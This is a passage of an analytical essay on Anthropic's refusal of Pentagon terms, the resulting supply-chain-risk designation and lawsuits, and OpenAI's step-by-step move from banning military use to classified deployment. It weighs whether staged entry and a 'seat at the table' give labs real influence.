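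The careful lab's score of 6 assumes that it keeps the employees who make it careful. If its safety researchers quit over the contract and its harm rises to 8, the threshold becomes 80%. A lab that refuses may find it easier to hire such people. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Gold reports that one current OpenAI employee told CNN that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show that those colleagues would move to Anthropic.

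Supplying a national security customer can also make a lab less willing to refuse later. After a few years the lab has revenue, cleared engineers and personal relationships that depend on the customer, and each new request is only slightly more sensitive than the last. This is a particular problem for the staged approach, which works only if somebody is prepared to stop at one of the checks. On the other hand, a lab that has never supplied anything can't influence the customer by threatening to withdraw.

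### Anthropic as a supplier

Anthropic is the best test of these claims because it supplied the Pentagon on secret systems for longer than its rivals did and then refused a demand. In November 2024 it joined Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analytics company and major defence contractor, to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) lists the intended uses as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and preparing for urgent operations. According to The Decoder, Claude was already available in Palantir's cloud environment for secret data.

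Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million, the same as OpenAI's and Google's, but Anthropic was well ahead of them on classified systems. Amodei says it was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, until shortly before March 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Defence personnel liked Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, because it was easy to use.

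Anthropic entered classified settings early and set limits on use, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it delayed its entry because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready. Judged by the staged approach, Anthropic skipped the early steps. But limits on use still apply once a lab is working on the most sensitive networks, when a delay no longer protects anyone.

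For more than a year Anthropic's arrangement seems to have worked. Amodei wrote that its contracts had never included the two excluded uses and that, to his knowledge, the exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If so, a supplier could set limits. But the limits may have lasted because nobody in the Pentagon yet wanted the excluded uses.

The government also influenced the lab. Anthropic gave it a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, and in later negotiations offered to loosen them further if it could keep the two exclusions, according to The Indian Express' *Pentagon standoff is a decisive moment*. This could be the gradual loss of resolve that critics of supplying the government predict. It may also have been sensible tailoring, since a model that declines to discuss weapons is of little use to a military analyst. Anthropic did eventually refuse, which counts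 against the first interpretation.

### The February deadline

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a memo calling on AI companies to remove restrictions on their technology. Around that time, lawyers for Anthropic and the Pentagon were exchanging emails about a contract. Semafor reports that Anthropic's leaders worried the military might use the models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives, and that the Pentagon rejected the company's requests for more control.

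The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems and designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to work on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the designation implies that Claude is a security risk and invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

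He refused the day before the deadline, but accepted that the department could choose another contractor and promised to help with a smooth handover. On the Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic replied that day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it had not yet heard directly from the department or the White House about the state of the talks. Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that OpenAI struck its own deal hours after Trump's order.

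The government did much more than change suppliers. It banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, and Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, because the country was in the middle of major combat operations.

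That offer had some value, because the military had used Claude in recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, and an analyst said removing it would be "painful", Semafor reports. Claude was also popular, and it had no competitor on the classified cloud until OpenAI's deal. Anthropic therefore had about as strong a bargaining position as a supplier could hope for, yet it could not keep two limits on uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for.

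This is strong evidence against the simple version of the seat-at-the-table argument, which holds that a lab gains influence as its customer comes to depend on it. Here, dependence seems to have made the lab's objections more alarming. Defence officials told Axios they were concerned that Anthropic might question the use of its technology at critical moments, which the company denies it would do. An army can tolerate the opinions of a firm that supplies its office software much more easily than those of a firm it relies on during an operation.

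The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic had ruled out. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November 2026 CNBC interview in which Emil Michael said the company's terms of service barred battlefield management and weapons development. That is far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic asked for in the talks, though Michael may have had its standard terms in mind. He was also a party to the dispute, and had called Amodei a "liar" in February.

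### Two lawsuits, two results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's ban in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). In her order, she called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

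In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the Washington court applied, covers the risk that "any person" will. The majority therefore thought the Pentagon could designate Anthropic without showing that the company had hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.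 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. That assertion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour, so its ruling doesn't settle which account is true. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its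 claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has won one case, in which Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but it is losing the other, and the second designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. By early December the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case.

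The appeals ruling weakens the bargaining position of other labs too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that American firms whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational requirements could now face a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. A lab may give the government grounds to exclude it by training its model to refuse certain requests or by writing limits into a contract.

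Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, thinks the Pentagon deserves this kind of power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in his view it can't expect to take the work and impose conditions. He argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. He has a point about reliability, since soldiers need to know in advance whether a tool will work. A model's unexpected refusals are a problem for that reason, but soldiers can learn of a clear exclusion in advance from the contract.

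OpenAI's contract also includes limits, and the government has not designated OpenAI, so officials don't seem to regard every restriction as a threat. Lin found that the Pentagon acted because it wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. If so, other labs would have understood the warning even if the government never designates another company.

### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal turned a private contract negotiation into a public argument about military AI. Leaders in national security, business and technology objected to the threatened designation in a letter to the senior members of the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reproduces the letter. Altman told his staff that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry".

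It also seems to have affected a rival's terms. On 26 February Amodei complained about the government buying Americans' personal data. Four days later OpenAI announced new contract wording that covers surveillance through commercially acquired personal data. Critics of OpenAI's first published terms deserve some of the credit, but Amodei had brought the problem to a large audience.

Anthropic was able to do this partly because it was already a supplier. If it had stayed out of defence from the start, a statement about what it would never allow would have attracted little attention. This supports taking part, but it fits poorly with the seat-at-the-table argument, because Anthropic got its results by risking its position as a supplier and then losing it.

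Gold reports that some OpenAI employees were frustrated to see Anthropic portrayed as heroic after years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir that had received little scrutiny. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic's critics had far less to say in 2024, when Claude entered a secret environment, than OpenAI's critics had in 2026. It also shows how little outsiders can learn about a supplier's influence while the supplier and the government are getting along, since they heard about the two limits mainly because the talks failed. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse.

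But rivals took Anthropic's place. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard before the deadline, OpenAI signed within hours of Trump's order, and Google reached an agreement later. In hindsight, the chance of replacement was close to 100%, and with the invented numbers, refusing was the worse choice because it led to 10 units of harm, compared with 6 for taking part.

The figure of 6 assumes a careful lab supplying on careful terms, but Anthropic didn't have that option, because the Pentagon had demanded that it give up its two limits. If supplying without them would have done 9.5 units of harm, refusing added very little harm. OpenAI's own account supports the same conclusion, since it says its agreement has more guardrails than any previous classified deal, including Anthropic's. If that is true, OpenAI was no worse a supplier than Anthropic had been.

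OpenAI can also make the replacement argument, that if it had refused, xAI, a less careful lab, would have taken its place. But Axios reported that officials did not see xAI's model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude. If OpenAI and Google had both refused to sign, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a weaker model and Anthropic's two limits, though it might still have chosen the weaker model. Whatever its intentions, OpenAI spared the Pentagon that choice by signing when it did, and made it easier to punish Anthropic for limits that OpenAI said it shared.

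The episode is only a weak test of whether supplying the government makes a lab less willing to refuse it. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was small for a company of its size, although the designation threatened a far larger loss. The next refusal may cost more, because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion and now has public shareholders who may care a good deal about a quarrel with the government.

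### What OpenAI gained

Altman argued for taking part when he spoke to OpenAI's staff on 3 March. According to Gold, he said governments should work with labs like OpenAI that enforce safety standards, rather than with companies that have fewer protections. He hoped OpenAI would have the best models, which would encourage the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also told staff that OpenAI can't weigh in on individual uses, such as whether a particular military operation is good or bad. So he had in mind influence over the general conditions under which a model runs, which would do little to address a researcher's worries about particular wars.

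The Pentagon expelled Anthropic even though Pentagon staff preferred its model, which counts against the idea that the best model wins the best terms. Some evidence does support Altman, however. In May Michael said the government was handling Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding and patching software flaws, as "a separate national security moment". A good enough model may get the government to listen even to a blacklisted lab, but Anthropic stayed on the blacklist, and on 20 November Michael still called it a supply-chain risk.

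OpenAI also said it would have a place in a working group that the Pentagon planned to set up with frontier labs, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. It described the group as a forum for dialogue about new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, which is much less than the power to make decisions.

OpenAI's requests on behalf of other labs are a better measure of its influence. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. The Pentagon designated Anthropic anyway, days after the deal, and later defended the decision in court.

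It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever offered OpenAI's terms to the other labs. On 5 March Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been having productive conversations with the department about working together within Anthropic's two exceptions, but he did not mention an offer of OpenAI's terms. Google's later contract has different restrictions, which Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's. So even if the Pentagon did offer every lab the same terms, each lab still has to bargain for its own limits.

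## The stages: OpenAI's path from a ban to classified networks

A lab can set limits without bargaining over them, by choosing which jobs to accept and when. OpenAI banned military use of its models in 2023 and agreed to run them on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. In between, it took several smaller steps and turned down at least one other.

### From a ban to drone defence

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. This left no obvious room for selling to a defence ministry. But Microsoft resold OpenAI's models, and unnamed sources told WIRED, as relayed by Gizmodo, that the Pentagon was experimenting with Microsoft's version as early as 2023. When asked that year whether it would enforce the ban, OpenAI declined to say. The ban therefore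 seems to have restricted OpenAI's own sales but done little to control where its models were used.

In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the policy page and removed the words "military and warfare". The rules still did not allow users to harm people or "develop or use weapons". OpenAI did not announce the change, and WIRED later reported that several employees learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The company first said it wanted to make the page clearer and more readable. This is hard to believe as a full explanation, since "military and warfare" was already clear. A spokesperson then gave a better reason, saying OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fits its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

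The new policy still restricted harm but no longer restricted a type of customer. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on machine learning safety who had worked with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and legal compliance over safety. Suchman, the anthropologist, predicted that it would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work wasn't weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought this distinction was disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the software commanders use.

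In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) explained how it would choose national security work. Two internal teams would assess each proposed use against the usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI called this "a careful, measured approach" and suggested projects in scientific research, logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. It has not since come closer to publishing criteria before taking a step. But the values are so broad that an outsider could not use them to predict a refusal. Supporters of almost any defence project can claim that it would "protect people from harm", and OpenAI did not describe a test that a project might fail.

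OpenAI did decline that year to join FedStart, a Palantir programme through which other software companies can offer their products inside Palantir's government-approved systems. It told employees that the programme was too high-risk, according to WIRED. The refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's caution was real, because it put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic went into business with Palantir in November and got onto classified networks well before OpenAI did.

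The refusal kept OpenAI out of Palantir's programme, but OpenAI's models still entered classified work. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes how Microsoft and Palantir had partnered in August 2024 to offer AI services, centred on OpenAI's GPT-4, to American defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. OpenAI could say that Microsoft was responsible for those deployments, but that makes little difference to someone who worries about what the models do.

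In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence contractor. They would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data so that the system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). WIRED reported that OpenAI told staff the partnership covered only unclassified work. In a press release from Anduril (2024), Altman said the partnership would help protect American military personnel and teach the national security community to use AI responsibly.

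This was only six weeks after OpenAI had suggested logistics and translation. Drone defence is far closer to combat than either, even if the work is unclassified and the target has nobody on board. It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's usage policies, which the company had summarised in October as forbidding anyone to use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". Enemy drones are property, and defending against them usually means destroying them. OpenAI could reasonably say that its models would only spot the drone and leave the response to Anduril's equipment or a soldier. Suchman had predicted this distinction in January.

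### The pilot and the office chatbot

OpenAI said the Pentagon pilot that began in June 2025 would help the department "transform its administrative operations", and gave health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence as examples. But the Pentagon's own notice, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025), described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) also reported that the contract covered frontline operations as well as back-office work.

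The paperwork that Biddle obtained supports the Pentagon's description. All four labs' contracts refer to refining their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and later versions added items that the government has blacked out. The Pentagon paid only $2 million of the possible $200 million up front, so the pilot was small in that respect. But it covered everything from health care to warfighting, so it already included some sensitive work and wasn't just a first step towards it.

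OpenAI did keep one important limit. The Pentagon could use the prototypes only as OpenAI's rules allowed, and those rules still banned weapons. PhoneArena's *The Pentagon wants smarter tools, so it called ChatGPT's creator* quotes OpenAI's announcement: "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines".

That limit lasted about eight months on paper. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and accepted the condition that the department could put it to "all lawful uses". The work was mild by the standards of defence work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summaries of policy documents, drafts of contracts and compliance checklists, all unclassified. The company argued that people who defend the country should have the best tools, and that taking part could help it shape the technical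 norms for government AI.

Semafor reports that the announcement followed months of deliberation about whether employees would accept the deployment. Some employees supported it because they didn't want to give xAI's Grok an advantage. OpenAI gave up its say over acceptable uses but kept the model's ordinary guardrails, so ChatGPT could still refuse the same requests from soldiers that it would refuse from anyone else. Google and xAI had gone further and removed some of their models' restrictions.

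Accepting "all lawful uses" was a small concession for a tool that drafts memos. But a lab that has accepted those terms for office work will find it harder to object when the Pentagon asks for the same terms on a classified network.

On 6 February OpenAI signed an expanded version of the 2025 contract. The copy the government released called for models with "minimal refusal rates", and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed text, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Hours later the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and that the company rejected it, but neither side has produced the final contract to prove it.

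The agreement on classified networks followed on 27 February, 18 days after the GenAI.mil announcement. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that Altman announced it late that night and said the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's safety principles. OpenAI said its safeguards had not been ready before then. It did not provide models for drones and other devices in the field, and a few days later it excluded the intelligence agencies too.

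Soldiers were not yet using ChatGPT on GenAI.mil during those 18 days, so OpenAI could not have learned anything from their use of it. In June an OpenAI manager still expected a launch in early July, subject to security certification, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. The Department of War launched the unclassified service, under the name ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August, six months after OpenAI agreed to the classified step.

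This is a serious problem for describing the sequence as staged, because the office work was supposed to supply evidence for the next decision. OpenAI may have learned something from the 2025 pilot, although it has published no results. It may also have used "readiness" to mean only that its own engineers had finished building the safeguards. Finished safeguards are useful, but they aren't evidence from an earlier stage.

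### Four ways to go slowly

"Step by step" can refer to at least four scales, and a lab can move up one without moving up the others.

- Secrecy. The lab starts on unclassified networks and moves to secret and then top secret ones.
- Customer. It supplies military offices and commands before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.
- Task. It starts with office work and leaves target selection until last.
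- Location. It runs the model in data centres before allowing it onto drones or other devices in the field.

The table places OpenAI's steps on these scales, as far as public information allows. The last row is a deal with NATO that OpenAI announced in November.

| Step | Secrecy | Customer | Task | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, 2023 | No direct work | None directly; the Pentagon went through Microsoft | Experiments | Microsoft's cloud |
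| Policy change, January 2024 | Unclear | DARPA | Cyber defence | Unclear |
| Anduril, December 2024 | Unclassified | A defence contractor | Drone defence | Unclear |
| Pilot, June 2025 | Apparently unclassified | The Pentagon's AI office | Office work to warfighting | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil, February 2026 | Unclassified | The whole department | Mostly office work | Government cloud |
| Classified agreement, February 2026 | Classified | The military, without intelligence agencies | Any lawful task outside the red lines | Cloud only |
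| NATO, November 2026 | Unclear | A military alliance | Cyber defence | Unclear |

OpenAI's deployments became more secret step by step, but there was no such steady progression in how close their tasks came to violence. The company went from cyber defence to shooting down drones, then to a pilot that mixed health care with warfighting, and only after that to a chatbot for memos. OpenAI will therefore look patient to someone who cares mainly about secrecy, but not to someone who cares about how close the models get to violence, because it reached the battlefield early and did the office work later.

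The scales also diverge within the classified agreement. Keeping the models in the cloud makes it very hard to use them inside an autonomous drone, which has to keep working when the enemy jams its connection. Barak doubted that a large cloud-based model was ever a realistic choice for that job, so the Pentagon gave up little by accepting this limit. The limit doesn't stop an officer at a desk from asking the same model to rank targets. Central Command, which ran the bombing of Iran, used Claude for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal story that Biddle cites.

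On the customer scale, the exclusion of intelligence agencies keeps out certain agencies but leaves room for the kind of work they do. Military commands have their own intelligence staff, and OpenAI's published contract language includes a paragraph on how "intelligence activities" must handle private information. The 27 February contract also lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. It's unclear whether NSA employees may use ChatGPT Mil, since the Pentagon built it for all its staff and the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

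The agreement sets a firm lower stage only for location. It sets almost none for tasks, because "all lawful purposes" covers both a spare-parts forecast and a target list, as long as a human remains responsible wherever the rules require one. Any gradual move from one to the other depends on how OpenAI and the Pentagon choose to introduce the models, and therefore on promises OpenAI made outside the published terms.

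### Promises after February, and what followed

Three days after the announcement, Barak wrote that Altman had promised to deploy gradually, "starting in the least risky and most familiar domains first", which Barak called essential. But the least risky domains can differ from the most familiar ones. OpenAI knows a great deal about software and cybersecurity, yet a model that finds flaws in code for a military customer isn't low-risk. Lower-risk work, such as scheduling military meals, is probably new to OpenAI.

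Barak's condition was that target selection wait for very extensive testing, but he gave no figures. It isn't clear how many mistakes would be too many, who would run the tests, or whether OpenAI could stop the Pentagon from using the model for targeting in the meantime. The intent is admirable, but OpenAI hasn't published the condition as a rule.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies is more definite. On 2 March OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that agencies like the NSA would not use its services, and that serving them "would require a new agreement". According to Barak, the company's leaders also committed to announcing any change. Outsiders can check this promise, unlike most of the others. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement with any of those agencies.

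But both parties can meet the requirement for a new agreement simply by signing one. OpenAI hasn't explained what it would need to learn from its work with the military before supplying the NSA. The exclusion could last ten years or end next month without breaking the company's promise.

ChatGPT Mil fits Altman's promise well. The Department of War describes it as a tool for documents, planning, logistics and administration, approved for sensitive but unclassified information. The GenAI.mil platform already had 1.7 million users when ChatGPT Mil was added, according to Fortune (2026), so even the mildest stage began at a large scale. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* recorded in February that the platform had passed a million users within two months of its launch. A lab that wanted to catch problems while they were small would normally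 start with fewer people, although mistakes in compliance checklists are easy to recover from. It is not clear when OpenAI's models began running on the classified networks, so outsiders can't tell whether this milder use came first.

In March, OpenAI was considering work for NATO. Altman at first gave the impression that this meant all of the alliance's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him and said that only unclassified ones were under discussion, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. On 17 November, OpenAI announced that NATO had access to its Daybreak cybersecurity tools for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and developing fixes, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*.

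Cyber defence is familiar to OpenAI, which has worked on it with DARPA since at least 2024, and the deal's purpose is to protect networks. To that extent it is what Altman promised. But NATO's use is considerable, at up to 300 billion tokens a month according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. A token is a fragment of text, usually a bit shorter than a word, so this is something like 200 billion words. The head of the NATO agency involved said it would study its usage patterns as it expanded, but his aim was to control costs and compare suppliers.

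That month, participants in a NATO exercise called Crossed Swords also used Daybreak to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the operators also deployed the agents. The organisers emphasised human oversight, and an exercise is a sensible place to find out how such agents fail, but the agents were for "cyber operations", which can include attacks.

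Daybreak also varies how readily the model refuses, which the other four do not. According to CyberScoop, one version has weaker cybersecurity safeguards than OpenAI's ordinary models, and another is trained specifically to find and exploit software flaws and is less likely to refuse requests that could serve attack or defence. OpenAI hasn't made clear which of them NATO uses. There is a good reason to offer such models, because an engineer often can't confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, and a model that refuses can't help with that. In February, though, OpenAI had assured the public that it would not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". Giving approved defenders weaker guardrails doesn't break that promise, but it shows that OpenAI will adjust a model's refusals to suit a security customer.

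### Patience or retreat

A sympathetic observer can say that OpenAI waited until it was ready. It accepted classified work two years after lifting its ban. It rejected FedStart when a rival was willing to work with Palantir, kept the Anduril project unclassified, and left ChatGPT's guardrails in place when Google and xAI loosened theirs. Even when it accepted classified work, it kept its models off field devices and away from the intelligence agencies.

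A critic can describe the same events as a series of limits that OpenAI dropped whenever they got in the way. The company dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, the condition that the Pentagon follow OpenAI's usage policies in February 2026, and the restriction to unclassified work later that month. Lazzaro was already calling this a "slippery slope" in October 2024, because OpenAI was seeking military business that it had forbidden a year earlier. The intervals also got shorter, from eleven months between the policy change and the Anduril deal to 18 days between the GenAI.mil announcement and the classified agreement.

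Whether the critic or the sympathetic observer is right depends on whether OpenAI learned something before each step that justified it, and whether it would have stopped if it had learned something else. The list of dropped limits doesn't prove the critic right, because even a perfectly careful lab would drop limits one after another in a staged approach and leave much the same list. Nor does waiting prove the sympathetic observer right, since a company can also wait because the customer hasn't offered enough.

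OpenAI explained after entering classified networks that its safeguards hadn't been ready earlier, but it didn't specify what had been missing. Outsiders could check this explanation if OpenAI had published criteria beforehand. For example, it could have announced in 2024 that it would enter classified networks only when cleared staff could monitor use there and its filters had caught some stated share of forbidden requests in tests. Anyone could then have asked in February 2026 whether it had met those conditions. The values it published in October 2024 are too vague to serve as such criteria, because different people applying them could have approved the same step in 2024 or rejected it in 2026.

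Some of the criteria might have to stay secret, since a detailed list of what the filters miss would help people evade them. That reason doesn't apply to who must approve a step, which kinds of test the model must pass, or how long the earlier stage must last.

OpenAI's refusal to join FedStart is also informative, because it shows that in 2024 somebody at the company could turn down a defence partnership and be obeyed. But OpenAI has not explained what made FedStart too risky, or why that reason no longer applied in 2026, when it entered classified networks by another route. The refusal supports the sympathetic account if the risk was technical and OpenAI fixed it, but supports the critic if the risk was mainly to OpenAI's reputation and fell once Google, xAI and Anthropic had all signed with the Pentagon.

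It would be even better evidence if OpenAI had reversed a step because of what it found, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The closest example is the wording it added on 2 March, which tightened the surveillance limits and excluded the NSA. The critic has to admit that OpenAI added limits, but it did so after a weekend of public criticism and before anyone had used the models on a classified network, so the change can't have been a response to anything OpenAI learned from a deployment.

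On balance, the sympathetic account fits 2024 fairly well, apart from the Anduril deal, and the critic's account fits February 2026 better. How OpenAI handles the next request from an intelligence agency could settle more of the disagreement than further argument about the past. OpenAI could publish now what it would need to observe in its military work before serving the NSA, and which results would make it refuse. If it instead signs a new agreement and explains afterwards that it had become ready, it will be repeating what it did in February.

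## The decision of February 2026: ready or rushed

Outsiders can examine OpenAI's move onto classified networks more closely than any other step, because Altman discussed it in public as it happened. On Saturday 28 February, OpenAI said it had earlier stayed out of classified contracts because its safeguards and systems were not ready. That evening Altman admitted the deal "was definitely rushed".

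### From a phone call to an amendment

The negotiation took about two and a half days. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites New York Times reporting that Emil Michael called Altman on Wednesday 25 February and that the two had a rough framework within a day.

On Thursday evening Altman sent staff the memo in which he endorsed Anthropic's red lines, and the press reported it by Friday. According to Axios, he wrote that OpenAI would see whether a deal could fit its principles, and would hold more meetings with its safety teams the next day "before we decide what to do". He said he would ask for a contract covering all uses except unlawful ones and those unsuited to the cloud. He wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous".

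On Friday afternoon, just after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, Altman told an all-hands meeting that an agreement was emerging. Goldman reports that Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring around a model) and would not force a model to do a task it refused. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the company's leaders. The leaders worried that AI surveillance would threaten democracy, but seemed to accept that security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad. Altman announced the deal a few hours later.

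On Saturday OpenAI published its explanation with an excerpt from the contract, and Altman took questions on X with help from Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships. Asked whether the Pentagon might use the models to analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". Understanding AI points out that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from Americans' phones without a warrant and had defended the practice in a memo. In a more candid answer, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Mulligan said "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she added that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

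By Monday 2 March Altman had gone back to Michael, and they had agreed on wording that covered purchased data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that nobody had formally signed it yet. Altman told staff that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Gold reports that he again called the rush a "mistake" at a staff meeting on Tuesday.

### Whether both claims can be true

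A company can spend months building safeguards and then settle the terms of a contract in a few days. The Intercept describes the 27 February document as the latest version of OpenAI's existing Pentagon agreement, so the company's lawyers also had an earlier version to start from. Altman said OpenAI had turned down earlier classified deals that Anthropic accepted, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. The researcher who told WIRED that the company had measured twice may have had those refusals in mind.

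But Altman said in the same session that OpenAI had at first planned only unclassified work, and that "this week things shifted into high gear on the classified side". This seems somewhat at odds with OpenAI's statement that it had been "working hard" to make a safe classified deployment possible. Perhaps its engineers had prepared for work that its leaders had no firm plan to accept, or perhaps they had built general filters and monitoring for other customers and expected to adapt them.

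Much of what people said about the safeguards that week concerned work not yet done. Kahn reports that the safeguards would include classifiers, which check each prompt and block those that seem to cross a red line, and might include further training of the models. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak also described the safeguards as future work. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi (2026), who relies partly on private sources, wrote that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. If that is right, OpenAI was ready only to start preparing its models for deployment.

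A defender of the decision could reply that signing a contract doesn't itself deploy a model. Altman had told staff that OpenAI would control which models it deployed and where, so it could have held models back until they passed its tests. In that case, the check before deployment matters more than the one before signing, but outsiders don't know what the deployment check involved.

The defence has a weakness, though. OpenAI said that its safety stack, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and contract together protect its red lines, but it rewrote part of the contract within three days. At least one of those safeguards therefore wasn't ready on Friday.

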